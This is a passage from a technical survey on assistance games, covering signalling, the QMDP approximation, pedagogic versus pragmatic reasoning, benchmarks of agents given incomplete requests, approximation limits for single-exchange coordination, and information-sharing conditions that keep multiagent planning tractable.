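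A message that identifies the goal is rarely too long to send. Picking out one of $|\Theta|$ goals takes about $\log_2|\Theta|$ bits, so identifying one of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible Minecraft houses takes only about 1,330 bits, or about 170 characters of plain text. People have more trouble putting all of θ into words. If they can't, a single well-chosen action sometimes reveals the goal just as quickly.

### What a message is worth

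*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) proves that when messages are free, teammates can do no better than to tell each other everything they observe. Under any other rule, such as staying silent, hinting or lying, each teammate's messages depend on what they observe. Teammates who share everything can therefore work out what each would have said under that rule and act on that alone, so they do at least as well.

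If a team's observations together determine the state, letting the players send messages without penalty reduces planning from NEXP-complete to P-complete. This condition holds in an assistance game where the goal is the only hidden information. The planner can also wait until the human reveals the goal, then solve only the MDP for that goal.

The players still have to divide the work. Soup needs one unit of meat, so two cooks who know the dish will spoil it if they both add meat. They need a shared plan for each dish, such as the human adding the tomatoes and the assistant adding everything else.

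In Goldman and Zilberstein's model, each message carries a penalty. In the worst case, planning is then as hard as it is without messages, because the penalty may be so high that the best policy never sends one. They also show that if all messages carry the same penalty and the players' observations together determine the state, no language beats reporting one's latest observation, so promises and instructions add nothing. This result fails if penalties differ, because a robot might then do better to send one of its coordinates than both.

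In an assistance game the human's private observation is θ, so the only message the human needs is a statement of the goal. The human must still choose when to speak, and silence can also convey information. Suppose the human in the two-step kitchen always starts with bread, the dishes are equally likely, and each message lowers the payoff by $c$. Without messages, the pair succeeds half the time. If the human always names the dish, the expected payoff is $1-c$. If the players have agreed that silence means a sandwich, the human speaks only when they want soup, and the expected payoff is $1-c/2$.

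### Acting as if the answer were about to arrive

When the human doesn't state the goal, an assistant can still plan as if the goal were about to be revealed. *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) introduced this idea as QMDP, which chooses each action as if all uncertainty would vanish right after it. When the goal is what's hidden, QMDP gives the myopic score that Fern and colleagues used to decide which door to open. It takes little computation because the planner only has to solve an MDP for each goal.

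The pretence makes QMDP's value estimates too high, since extra information can never hurt a single decision maker. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) uses a guessing game to show how large the error can be. The hidden state is x or y, with equal odds. A correct guess earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and either ends the game. The player can also wait, which gives no information and switches the state with probability 0.2. Waiting is pointless, so the best policy is to guess at once, for an expected reward of 0.5. The table gives the estimated value of the game at a discount of 0.9, under different assumptions about when the player learns the state.

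| When the player learns the state | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Before acting | 1.00 |
| After one step (QMDP) | 0.90 |
| With a delay of one step | 0.72 |
| With a delay of two steps | 0.55 |
| Never (the true game) | 0.50 |

A QMDP player prefers to wait because it expects to know the state afterwards. It faces the same choice at the next step, so it waits forever and earns nothing.

For the same reason, a QMDP assistant won't spend a step asking "soup or sandwich?", since it expects to learn the answer anyway.

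*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, a 2017 paper on robots that help people steer them, argues that this weakness matters less for assistance because the user provides input all the time, so evidence about the goal arrives without the robot looking for it. Many earlier systems predicted a single goal and helped only once they were confident, which could leave the user without help for much of the task. A QMDP robot can start sooner. For example, if two objects both lie ahead of the hand, moving forward helps with either, even when they are equally likely to be the goal.

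QMDP is exactly right if the human's next move reveals the goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identified a class of games in which it does.

### Two shapes and four levels of reasoning

The assistant, which moves second in these games, reasons through a short chain of imagined players:

- Level 0 is a solo human, who picks good moves for someone working alone.
- Level 1 is a literal assistant, which assumes a solo human, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and usually gives the reply that QMDP recommends, with occasional errors.
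- Level 2 is a pedagogic human, who predicts the literal assistant's reply to every possible move and picks the move with the best outcome.
- Level 3 is a pragmatic assistant, which assumes a pedagogic human, updates its belief accordingly and gives the best reply.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac test this on a small building task. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1.

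| Human's block, then assistant's | Reward if wide | Reward if tall |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

A perfectly rational solo human who wants the wide shape always starts at the side. One who wants the tall shape starts there half the time, because either order works. If the literal assistant initially gives the wide shape probability $b$, then after seeing a block at the side its belief is

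$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. Assuming a more rational human can't raise it, because even a perfect solo builder of the tall shape would start at the side half the time. There is a ceiling whenever a move is best for two goals. If $k$ moves are tied for best for the true goal and $m$ for the other, the belief can't exceed $mb/(mb+k(1-b))$.

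The ceiling is below one half when $b$ is below one third. With $b=0.2$, a block at the side raises the assistant's belief in the wide shape to only 0.33, so the assistant puts a block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human starts on top instead, the assistant becomes certain of the tall shape and adds a block at the side. The human gets the tall shape either way and cannot correct the assistant.

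The pedagogic human avoids this problem by taking the literal assistant's errors into account. Suppose the literal assistant is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and again starts from $b=0.2$. After a block at the side, the assistant is unsure and replies at the side with probability 0.34. After a block on top, it is certain of the tall shape, so the probability that it mistakenly replies on top is only 0.12. The human's expected rewards are then as follows.

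| Human's move | Expected reward if wide | Expected reward if tall |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A pedagogic human therefore starts at the side for the wide shape and on top for the tall one. If this human never errs, a pragmatic assistant that sees a block at the side is certain that the goal is the wide shape and completes it. This holds for every prior strictly between 0 and 1.

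### When one round is enough

To say when this works in general, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac define a pedagogic leverage map, which lists the unambiguous signals for each goal. Let $A^*(\theta)$ be the set of the pedagogic human's best actions for goal θ. Then

$$L(\theta)=\begin{cases}A^*(\theta) & \text{if } A^*(\theta)\cap A^*(\theta')=\emptyset \text{ for every other goal } \theta',\\ \emptyset & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

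The second condition is that signalling costs nothing. Let $Q^O(s,a_H,a_A;\theta)$ be the value of a pair of moves if both players know the goal and play perfectly afterwards, and let $V^O(s;\theta)$ be the value of the best pair. The map has zero-cost pedagogy if

$$\max_{a_A}Q^O(s,a_H,a_A;\theta)=V^O(s;\theta)\quad\text{for every goal }\theta\text{ and every }a_H\in L(\theta).$$

A game is action-separable at a given state and belief if every goal has at least one signal and all the signals are free. The map here is the limit as both players' errors go to zero.

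The theorem is that in an action-separable game, the pedagogic human and the pragmatic assistant form an optimal joint policy for the whole remaining task. The human's first move makes the assistant certain of the goal and sacrifices no reward, so the pair gets as much reward as a team that knew the goal from the start. No joint policy can do better, so a fourth or fifth level of reasoning would not increase the reward.

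In the block task, both conditions hold, since each shape has its own first move and the pair still earns the full reward of 2. The paperclips and staples example fails the second condition, because a human with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 of reward to send the right signal.

The algorithm first computes the literal assistant's belief and reply for each human action, and from these the pedagogic human's values. It then collects the best actions for each goal, and stops if an action already belongs to another goal or costs any reward. Once the planner has the known-goal values, the running time is proportional to

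$$|\Theta|\cdot|A_H|\cdot|A_A|.$$

With ten dishes and twelve actions per player, there are 1,440 combinations of a dish and the two players' actions. The coordinator would have about 740 billion actions to choose from at a single step.

### Where the one-round argument stops

Each goal needs its own signal, so the human must have at least as many actions as there are goals. Actions that differ only in ways the task ignores count as one. For example, the human doesn't care where the structure stands, so placing the first block reveals nothing about the goal. This does no harm in the block task, because both shapes include a block beside the first one and another above it, so the assistant can safely add either.

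Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave open what happens if one action is the best signal for several goals. That action would narrow the possible goals without identifying the human's goal, and the players would need a plan for more than one step.

The theorem also describes the limit in which the human makes no errors, and with some priors the human must be very close to that limit. In these examples, the literal assistant stays at β = 1. With a prior of 0.2 for the wide shape, a block at the side raises the pragmatic assistant's belief to 0.42 if the human has β = 2 and to 0.71 if β = 5. With a prior of 0.01, the human's β must reach about 270 before the belief passes one half.

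The signal is so weak in that case because the literal assistant is nearly certain of the tall shape whatever the human does. It replies at the side after a side block with probability 0.128, and on top after a top block with probability 0.119, so a human who wants the tall shape has hardly any reason to prefer one move over the other. If the literal assistant made no errors, the two moves would be tied and the signal would disappear. The convention therefore depends on both players imagining a literal assistant that makes the same occasional errors, which is a lot to expect of the human.

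A pragmatic assistant can also do worse than a literal one if the human acts as if alone. With a prior of 0.2 on the wide shape, the literal assistant builds the wrong shape 20 percent of the time, whenever the human wants the wide one. The pragmatic assistant builds the wrong shape 40 percent of the time, because it takes every side block as a request for the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic assistants still give people more control, even when the model of the human is inaccurate. Someone who learns how the pragmatic assistant interprets blocks can get either shape, but nobody can get the literal assistant to build the wide one.

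### Do people state their goals?

A language model's user can type what they want, but this may not reveal all of θ, which includes everything that affects the reward, even rules and preferences the user doesn't think to mention. Several experiments from 2026 measured what happens when a request leaves some of this out.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or preparing a sales report. It tested five language models, each with four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools. Some requests were complete, while others omitted the goal, the context or the constraints. The agents got no reply if they asked a question, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of answers by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete task.

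| Missing from the request | Finished the task | Finished within the rules | Estimate with questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The estimates are generous, since they assume that one question is enough to get all the missing information. Even so, answers recover less than half of the loss caused by the missing goal. Across all incomplete requests, agents asked a question in only about one run in ten with three of the harnesses, and in about one in four with the fourth.

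Missing constraints are a different problem, because the agent has no sign that its information is incomplete. It finishes the job as often as before but breaks a rule every time. Agents could only guess at unstated rules, so this result is weaker evidence about their reasoning than about how much a user can lose by leaving out part of θ.

Agents also miss requirements that they could discover. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) built 205 scenarios in which the user leaves a requirement unstated, such as a privacy limit or an accessibility need, but an agent can find it by exploring its surroundings. The best of 16 models passed 48.3 percent of the scenarios.

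In *π-Bench* (2026), a simulated user starts each task with a brief request and withholds several requirements. The user answers relevant questions and eventually volunteers any requirement the assistant has neither handled nor asked about. Nine leading models of the time handled or asked about between 43 and 67 percent of these requirements before the user supplied them. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest share but still met 62 percent of the criteria for the finished work, close to the average, because the user had filled the gaps. Removing related earlier sessions with the same user lowered the share of requirements that three models handled or asked about by an average of 9.5 points, but lowered the quality of the finished work by only 2.5. What a user said in earlier sessions can therefore replace part of the current request.

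Asking more questions doesn't always help. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave four fairly small open-weight models standard planning puzzles in which the assistant knew only some of the human's goals. The models also saw the plan the human expected the assistant to follow, and had to name all of the human's goals. None asked a question unprompted, though the prompt requested an immediate answer.

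Sikes and Sreedharan then told three of the models to ask questions first, and had another language model, which knew the goals, play the human. On puzzles about stacking blocks, Google's Gemma model went from getting 13 percent exactly right to 42 percent. But on puzzles about planetary rovers, Alibaba's Qwen model fell from 52 to 37 percent. Across all the puzzles, 36 percent of Qwen's answers included goals the human didn't have, up from 11 percent when it didn't ask questions. Part of the problem was that the simulated human sometimes gave false or misleading replies, such as saying that the assistant's incomplete list of goals was complete.

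## How close to the best can a fast method come in a single exchange?

The one-round argument works only if every goal has its own signal. If a human has ten possible goals but only four useful actions, some actions must stand for several goals, and the players have to decide which goals to group together. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues worked out how well a fast method can do this when the human acts once and the assistant replies once. A polynomial-time method can reach 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible reward, but none can guarantee more unless RP = NP.

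They study an online assistance game, which repeats this exchange for $T$ rounds. The goal may change from round to round, but the whole sequence of goals is fixed before play starts. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### Choosing the replies first

A joint policy for one exchange assigns a human action to each goal and an assistant reply to each human action, so there are $|A_H|^{|\Theta|} \times |A_A|^{|A_H|}$ joint policies. The planner only has to choose the replies, because once they are fixed, it can find the human's best action for each goal by trying every action together with its reply.

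Suppose the human can press one of two buttons, which only send a signal. There are six equally likely goals and three possible replies. Reply A serves goals 1, 2 and 3, reply B serves 4, 5 and 6, and reply C serves 2, 3, 4 and 5. The players earn 1 if the reply serves the goal and 0 otherwise. This game has 2⁶ × 3² = 576 joint policies, but only nine ways to assign replies to buttons.

| Replies to the two buttons | Goals served |
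|---|---|
| A and B | 6 |
| A and C, or B and C | 5 |
| C for both | 4 |
| A for both, or B for both | 3 |

A greedy method picks replies one at a time, always choosing the one that serves the most new goals. Here it starts with C, which serves four goals. Either of the other replies then adds only one more, so the greedy method serves five goals and misses the best choice, A and B.

Reply A serves three new goals on its own but only one after C. A function is submodular if it always has these diminishing returns, meaning that an item adds no more to a large set than it would to a smaller set inside it:

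$$f(S\cup\{x\})-f(S)\ \le\ f(S'\cup\{x\})-f(S')\qquad\text{for } S'\subseteq S,\ x\notin S.$$

In an assistance game, each item $x$ is a pair of a human action and a reply, with reward $r(x;\theta)$ under goal θ. A set of pairs is worth as much as its best pair,

$$V_\theta(S)=\max\{\,r(x;\theta):x\in S\,\},$$

because the human will choose the action that leads to it. This function is submodular because a new pair helps only if it beats the best one so far. If the best pair earns 0.3, a pair worth 0.8 adds 0.5, but if the set already has a pair worth 0.6, the same pair adds only 0.2. Averaging over goals preserves this property.

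The planner can choose at most one pair for each human action, since the assistant needs a single reply to each. The sets that respect this limit form a matroid, which means that any subset of an allowed set is allowed, and that a smaller allowed set can always add some item from a larger one and remain allowed. For example, if one plan covers three buttons and another covers two, the larger plan includes a reply to some button that the smaller one doesn't cover, and the smaller plan can add that reply. A planner that adds one reply at a time can therefore always complete its plan.

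### Where the 63 percent comes from

When the human's actions are only signals, a short argument gives the greedy method's guarantee. Suppose there are $k$ signals and the best $k$ replies together earn $V$. Adding all of them to the planner's unfinished plan would close the gap between its current value and $V$. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of them must close $1/k$ of the gap by itself, and the greedy method picks a reply at least as good. After $k$ picks, the remaining gap is at most

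$$\left(1-\tfrac1k\right)^k V.$$

The greedy method earns at least 75 percent of the best reward with two signals, 67 percent with five and 65 percent with ten. As the number of signals grows, this guarantee falls toward 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2 percent. *Separating Coverage and Submodular* (2024) traces the guarantee to a 1978 proof by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher.

In the six-goal example, the greedy method served five of the six goals, which is better than its guarantee. It can also do exactly as badly as the guarantee allows. If there are eight goals and the three possible replies serve goals 1–4, 5–8 and 3–6, the replies tie at the start. A greedy method that starts with the third reply serves only six of the eight goals.

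Greedy choice can do worse when the human's actions also affect the reward. Suppose the human is equally likely to want a cheese sandwich or any dish with meat. The human puts down bread or tomatoes, and the assistant adds meat or cheese. Each useful pair serves one goal, so the pairs look equally useful at first, and the greedy method may start by choosing to add meat to bread. Tomatoes can't become a cheese sandwich, so the plan can then serve only the meat goal. Adding cheese to bread and meat to tomatoes would have served both goals. According to *Submodular Maximization Under A Matroid Constraint* (2018), the greedy method guarantees only half of the best value under a general matroid constraint.

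*Maximizing a Submodular Set Function subject to a Matroid Constraint* (Chekuri, Calinescu and Vondrák, 2007) raised the guarantee to 1 − 1/e for a large class of submodular functions, including averages of maxima like $V_\theta$. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a method developed in *Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization* (Si Salem, Özcan and colleagues, 2023), which also works when goals arrive one at a time.

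This method first solves an easier problem in which the assistant may mix replies. In the six-goal game, the assistant could assign half of A and half of B to each button. The planner scores each goal by adding up the shares of the replies that serve it, up to a maximum of 1. The total score is a concave function, so any local maximum is also a global maximum, and standard methods can find one quickly. The half-and-half plan gives every goal a share of 1, for the full score of 6.

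The planner then randomly rounds the mixed plan to a definite one. If it tosses a separate coin for each button, the buttons get different replies half the time, and the resulting plan serves all six goals. Otherwise, they get the same reply, and the plan serves three. The average is 4.5, or 75 percent of the mixed plan's score.

In general, a suitable rounding keeps at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the mixed score on average. Definite plans are among the mixed ones, so the best mixed score is at least as high as the best definite plan's value. The rounded plan therefore earns at least that fraction of the best reward on average. This also works for partial rewards, because the planner can split them into layers. For example, if the possible rewards are 0.3, 0.6 and 1, a pair worth 0.6 fills the two lowest layers, worth 0.3 each.

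### Why fast methods can't promise more

The button game is a version of maximum coverage, the problem of picking $k$ sets to cover as many elements as possible. Here the elements are the goals, the sets are the replies and $k$ is the number of buttons. Feige proved in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (1998) that guaranteeing more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the best possible coverage is NP-hard. It is hard even to distinguish collections in which some $k$ sets cover everything from collections in which no $k$ sets cover much more than 63 percent.

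Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that a better learning method could make this distinction. They would run it on the matching assistance game with randomly drawn goals and calculate the average reward of each pair of policies it produced. If any pair earned clearly more than 63 percent, a full cover must exist. The learner might draw an unrepresentative sample of goals, so the test succeeds only with some probability. This is why the theorem assumes RP ≠ NP rather than P ≠ NP.

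The problem is hard only when there are many goals and many human actions. With two goals, the planner can go through all $|A_H|^2$ rules the human could follow and work out the best replies to each. With three human actions and ten possible replies, the assistant has only 1,000 possible plans, but this rises to 10²⁰ with twenty human actions.

The hardness result is consistent with the faster planning update of Malik and colleagues, which finds the exact optimum and removes the same factor, the number of ways the human can match goals to actions. But the update still goes through all the assistant's plans, each of which specifies a reply to every human action. For one exchange, there are 256 plans if each player has four actions and ten billion if each has ten. The hardness proof shows that every exact method takes superpolynomial time in the worst case unless P = NP.

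A short horizon alone therefore doesn't make helping easy. Chu and Halpern had already found the same for teams in general in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games*, which proves that planning is NP-complete when two players with the same payoff each see a private clue and move once.

For such teams, even approximating the best strategy can be intractable. In a one-question quiz like the tile game, a referee checks the players' separate answers against a rule. Theorists call the task of choosing the best answers Label Cover. *Tight Running Time Lower Bounds for Strong Inapproximability of Maximum k-Coverage* (Manurangsi, 2019) recounts that it is NP-hard to distinguish games the players can always win from games they can win at most 1 percent of the time, and the same holds for any smaller fixed percentage. The 63 percent guarantee thus depends on how an assistance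 game divides knowledge between the players, as well as on how short the exchange is.

### How separate learners find a convention

So far, one planner has chosen both policies. In the online game, the human and the assistant learn separately and from different feedback. The human knows the goal and can work out what every other pair of actions would have earned. The assistant sees only the human's action, its own reply and the reward. In practice, the reward might be a rating after each exchange, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' assistant does not get.

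Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure the pair's success by its assistance regret,

$$R_T^\alpha=\alpha\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward the players earned in round $t$ and α = 1 − 1/e. If this regret grows more slowly than $T$, the players' average reward eventually reaches at least 63 percent of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned.

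To achieve this, the human privately runs the joint planner on all the goals seen so far. The planner produces a policy for each player, and the human follows their own as if the assistant were already following the other. The assistant knows nothing about this plan. For each human action, it runs a separate learning algorithm that tries different replies and gradually favours those that bring higher reward.

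As long as the human keeps the same policy, the assistant faces an ordinary learning problem. Whenever the human switches to a new one, old evidence about what a button means becomes misleading. The human should therefore switch rarely, and the assistant should adapt quickly when it happens. The regret is at most the sum of three parts:

- the regret of the joint planner itself,
- the assistant's tracking regret, which is what it loses compared with someone who knew the best replies for each stretch between switches,
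- a small allowance for the chance that the planner switches unusually often.

The tracking regret over $p$ stretches grows as $\sqrt{Tp}$. The planner can keep its own regret to about $\sqrt{T}$ while switching about $\sqrt{T}$ times, so the total grows as

$$\sqrt{T\cdot\sqrt{T}}=T^{3/4},$$

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the numbers of actions. Ignoring those, the average loss per round is 10 percent after 10,000 rounds and 1 percent after 100 million.

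The planner turns a mixed plan into a convention by rounding at random. If it drew new random numbers every round, the half-and-half plan for the two buttons would keep producing new conventions even though the plan hadn't changed. To limit switches, the planner uses the same random numbers in every round, so the convention can change only when the mixed plan does. It also uses an optimisation method that usually leaves the mixed plan unchanged.

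### What a shared code adds

The assistant spends much of its time rediscovering replies that the human already knows. If the players can agree on a code before play starts, the human can use it to tell the assistant the new replies after each switch. As an alarm, they choose a random string of human actions long enough that it is unlikely to occur by accident. When the assistant sees the alarm, it reads the next few actions as a description of its new policy.

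With four actions per player and a million rounds, the alarm takes 20 actions and the new policy takes four, one for each reply, so each switch uses 24 rounds. The chance of a false alarm over the whole game is less than one in a million. The regret now grows only as $T^{1/2}$, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

No method can improve on that rate. Even if the human has only one possible action, the assistant may have to learn which of two goals is slightly more common, which makes regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ unavoidable. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether the players could reach this rate without agreeing on a code.

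These guarantees take effect very late. Suppose each player has four actions, perfect play would earn 1 in every round, and the constant factors hidden in the bounds equal 1. Without a shared code, the bound guarantees no reward until the players have completed more than 200 billion rounds. A shared code reduces this to about 80 million rounds. Both figures describe the worst case, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say the bounds may depend too heavily on the numbers of actions. Learners could be much faster in practice, but the theorems don't show that they would be.

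The method is realistic for the assistant, which needs to know only its own actions and the rewards, but not for the human, who would have to solve a large optimisation problem after every exchange and stick to the resulting convention while the assistant made mistakes.

### Goals that react to play

The guarantee holds even if the human's goal changes every round, as long as the changes don't depend on what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the players can't match the best fixed code if each goal can depend on their earlier moves.

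Their example has three goals and two signals, and the players earn 1 only if the assistant names the goal. In hindsight, some fixed code would have served the two most frequent goals, which make up at least two thirds of the rounds. But in every round, nature can find a goal that the players will get right at most half the time. If they get goals 1 and 2 each right more than half the time, each of those goals must have its own signal, to which the assistant usually replies with that goal. That leaves no signal for goal 3, so nature picks it. The players therefore fall short of the best fixed code by at least one sixth of a point per round on average, however long they play.

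Being right half the time would still be 75 percent of two thirds, so this example doesn't break the weaker guarantee of 63 percent. Breaking that guarantee takes five goals and four signals. The best code then earns at least 0.8 per round, and 63.2 percent of 0.8 is about 0.506, slightly more than the half that nature allows. The shortfall grows with the number of goals, as long as there is one signal fewer than goals.

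Nature can do this because the players randomize separately. If they shared coin tosses that nature couldn't see, they could leave out one goal at random each round, and with three goals they would serve any given goal two thirds of the time.

Switching rarely is also risky against an opponent that reacts. *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2018) describes an opponent that penalises a learner for repeating its last action. With two actions, a learner that switches at most 30 times in 1,001 rounds has a regret of at least 470.

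The 63 percent guarantee doesn't cover goals that depend on earlier play. Few people choose their goals to defeat an assistant, but the guarantee also excludes someone who gets tired of soup because the assistant has made it all week.

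## Which ways of sharing information keep planning feasible in a partly hidden world?

In most of the problems so far, only the goal was hidden. Part of the world's state can be hidden too. For example, when a human and an assistant cook together, neither can be sure how salty the soup is. The human can taste it and the assistant can use a probe, but either may be wrong. If they don't share these observations, planning for the pair is NEXP-hard in general. Talking while they cook may make planning easier, depending on what they tell each other, how soon, and how much their observations reveal about the soup.

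### From full sharing to one-sided sharing

Under full sharing, each cook announces every taste and probe reading at once, which leaves the ordinary POMDP described earlier.

Players can also share information after a delay. Mahajan and Mannan describe *k*-step delayed sharing, where each player learns what the other saw and did *k* steps ago, and periodic sharing, where the players exchange everything every *k* steps. Both limit how much private information accumulates, but planning stays feasible only if the delay is short, because the number of prescriptions rises steeply with each private signal.

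Under one-sided sharing, one player knows everything the other knows. For example, a display might show the human every probe reading while the assistant never learns how the soup tastes. Peralez and colleagues study longer chains, such as a convoy of self-driving vehicles in which each vehicle passes all its data to the one behind.

One-sided sharing means each planning step takes much less computation. Suppose the human has privately received five two-valued signals, giving 32 possible sequences. Once the planner has fixed the assistant's action, it can choose the human's best action for each sequence separately. With two actions, that takes 64 comparisons instead of a search through the 4.3 billion prescriptions counted earlier. But the number of sequences still doubles with every signal, and after 30 signals there are more than a billion. Peralez and colleagues accordingly give a running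 time that is exponential in the horizon, compared with doubly exponential for the standard method.

### Why sharing needs informative observations

Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, looked for conditions that remove this exponential growth. They prove that planning is PSPACE-hard with only information sharing or only informative observations. This holds even if the planner settles for an approximate equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do much better by changing only their own.

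Both halves of the proof take a hard POMDP and add a second agent with only one possible action, so it can't help directly. In one half, the second agent observes nothing useful, so the decision maker still faces the original problem even when the agents share everything. In the other, the second agent observes the true state but can't share it, so the decision maker is no better off even though the agents' combined observations reveal the true state.

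Sharing also can't shorten the players' history, because it only moves observations from private to common information. If the players remember everything, the number of combinations of common and private information at step $h$ is at least

$$(|A|\cdot|O|)^{h-1},$$

where $|A|$ and $|O|$ are the numbers of joint actions and joint observations. To avoid this growth, the planner has to forget something.

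### How a planner can forget

It can do so safely if different hidden states produce noticeably different observations. Let $O$ be a matrix whose rows give the probability of each joint observation in each state, so that $O^\top b$ is the distribution of observations expected under belief $b$. The observability condition requires a constant κ > 0 such that, at every step and for every pair of beliefs,

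$$\|O^\top b-O^\top b'\|_1\ \ge\ \kappa\,\|b-b'\|_1 .$$

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose the soup is either bland or salty and a probe is right 85 percent of the time. Being certain the soup is bland and being certain it is salty are beliefs that differ by 2, while the readings they predict differ by 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, so κ is 1.4 / 2 = 0.7. κ would be 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one whose readings are unrelated to the soup. The condition applies to the two players' combined observations, so neither player has to be well informed alone.

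Informative observations gradually correct a wrong starting belief. The table shows two assistants that get the same run of "salty" readings from this probe while nobody changes the soup.

| "Salty" readings | Belief in salty, starting from 0.50 | Belief in salty, starting from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
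| 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

A planner can therefore discard everything older than $L$ steps, pretend that all states were equally likely at that point, and update from there. Using a result by Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, Liu and Zhang show that the average error in the belief is at most ε if

$$L\ \ge\ C\,\kappa^{-4}\log(|S|/\varepsilon)$$

for some constant $C$. The error can still be large after an unlucky run of misleading readings. Insisting on accuracy after every possible history could bring back the exponential growth.

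With suitable sharing, the planner then needs time of roughly

$$(|A|\cdot|O|)^{\,C\kappa^{-4}\log(|S|H/\varepsilon)},$$

where $H$ is the horizon. This is quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Suppose there are 100 states, 16 joint actions, four joint observations and 1,000 steps, with κ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1. If $C$ were 1, the planner would have to remember about 58 steps instead of 1,000. But there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ histories of that length, so the theorem is about how the difficulty grows and doesn't provide a practical planner.

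The experiments used much smaller problems. On the tiger task and a box-pushing task, with horizons of three to seven steps, a learning version of the method received higher rewards than two earlier methods in nine of ten comparisons. In separate tests with standard learning algorithms, shorter delays in sharing information generally led to faster learning and higher final rewards.

### Beliefs that don't depend on the strategy

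Liu and Zhang also need the players' beliefs to be strategy-independent. This means that the common information determines the probabilities of the state and of each player's private information, regardless of which policies the players followed.

Suppose the assistant sees the human add salt to soup. If the human salts only bland soup, the soup was probably bland, but if the human salts every soup, the assistant learns nothing about the taste. Its belief about the taste therefore depends on the human's policy. If the human reports one step later that the soup tasted bland, the assistant no longer has to infer the taste from the action, so its belief no longer depends on the policy.

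The planner needs this because it works backwards, solving the last step before it has chosen the policies for the earlier ones. Mahajan and Mannan explain that this works only if the value of the later steps doesn't depend on the earlier policies. The coordinator described earlier avoids this problem by including the effects of its past prescriptions in its belief. But it must then plan for every belief those prescriptions might have produced, and there can be far more of these beliefs than short histories.

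### From an equilibrium to the best joint policy

An equilibrium can be a poor result for an assistance game. The cooks who could make every sandwich but no soup were in equilibrium, since neither could do better by changing only their own policy. Finding the best joint policy is harder than finding an equilibrium because the planner must choose both players' prescriptions together at each step. Liu and Zhang prove that finding the best joint policy is NP-hard under one-step delayed sharing, even if the players' combined observations reveal the state perfectly. In a one-step task, each player has to act on a private observation before either can share theirs.

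The planner can still find the best joint policy in quasi-polynomial time under some sharing patterns, but others require further conditions. All the patterns below require observability, and the delay $d$ must be short.

| Sharing pattern | Who has private information | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Both share everything at once | Nobody | None |
| Assistant shares at once, human one step late | The human | None |
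| Both share one step late | Both | World and reward split into a separate part for each player |
| One player controls the world and shares at once, the other shares observations $d$ steps late | The other player | Reward is a sum of one term per player |
| Nobody affects the world, both share observations $d$ steps late | Both | Reward is a sum of one term per player |

The pattern in the second row suits an assistant best. The assistant has no private information, so the planner can fix the assistant's action and then find the human's best action for each possible taste. The cooks can still work on the same pot, and the reward can depend on what both of them do. The extra conditions in the other rows would rule out most joint cooking. If the world splits into separate parts, the assistant can't add anything to the human's soup. If the reward is a sum of separate terms, it can't depend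 on whether the two cooks' ingredients go together.

### Deciding what to tell each other

So far, the rules for sharing were fixed in advance. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, March 2026) lets the players decide what else to share, but penalizes this additional sharing. At each step, the players first choose which of their private observations and past actions to reveal, and then act on the world.

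The theory centres on quasi-classical information structures. In such a structure, if another player's earlier action can affect what you know, then you know everything that player knew when they acted. For example, the salt the human adds to the soup changes the assistant's later probe readings. The structure is therefore quasi-classical only if, by the time of those readings, the human has told the assistant everything they knew when they added the salt, including how the soup tasted. It is strictly quasi-classical if the assistant also knows how much salt the human added.

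Liu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, strictly quasi-classical structures have strategy-independent beliefs. The converse also holds if the players remember all their observations and actions. This makes strategy independence easier to check, because one can ask whether the players pass on what they knew and did.

Players don't need to report their actions if they report what they knew when choosing them. If the human reports each taste but not the amount of salt, the assistant can work out the amount from the taste and the agreed policy. The planner can therefore solve an easier version of the problem, in which the players also report these actions, and convert the solution back to the original problem without losing any reward.

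Planning becomes hard again if any one of four conditions fails:

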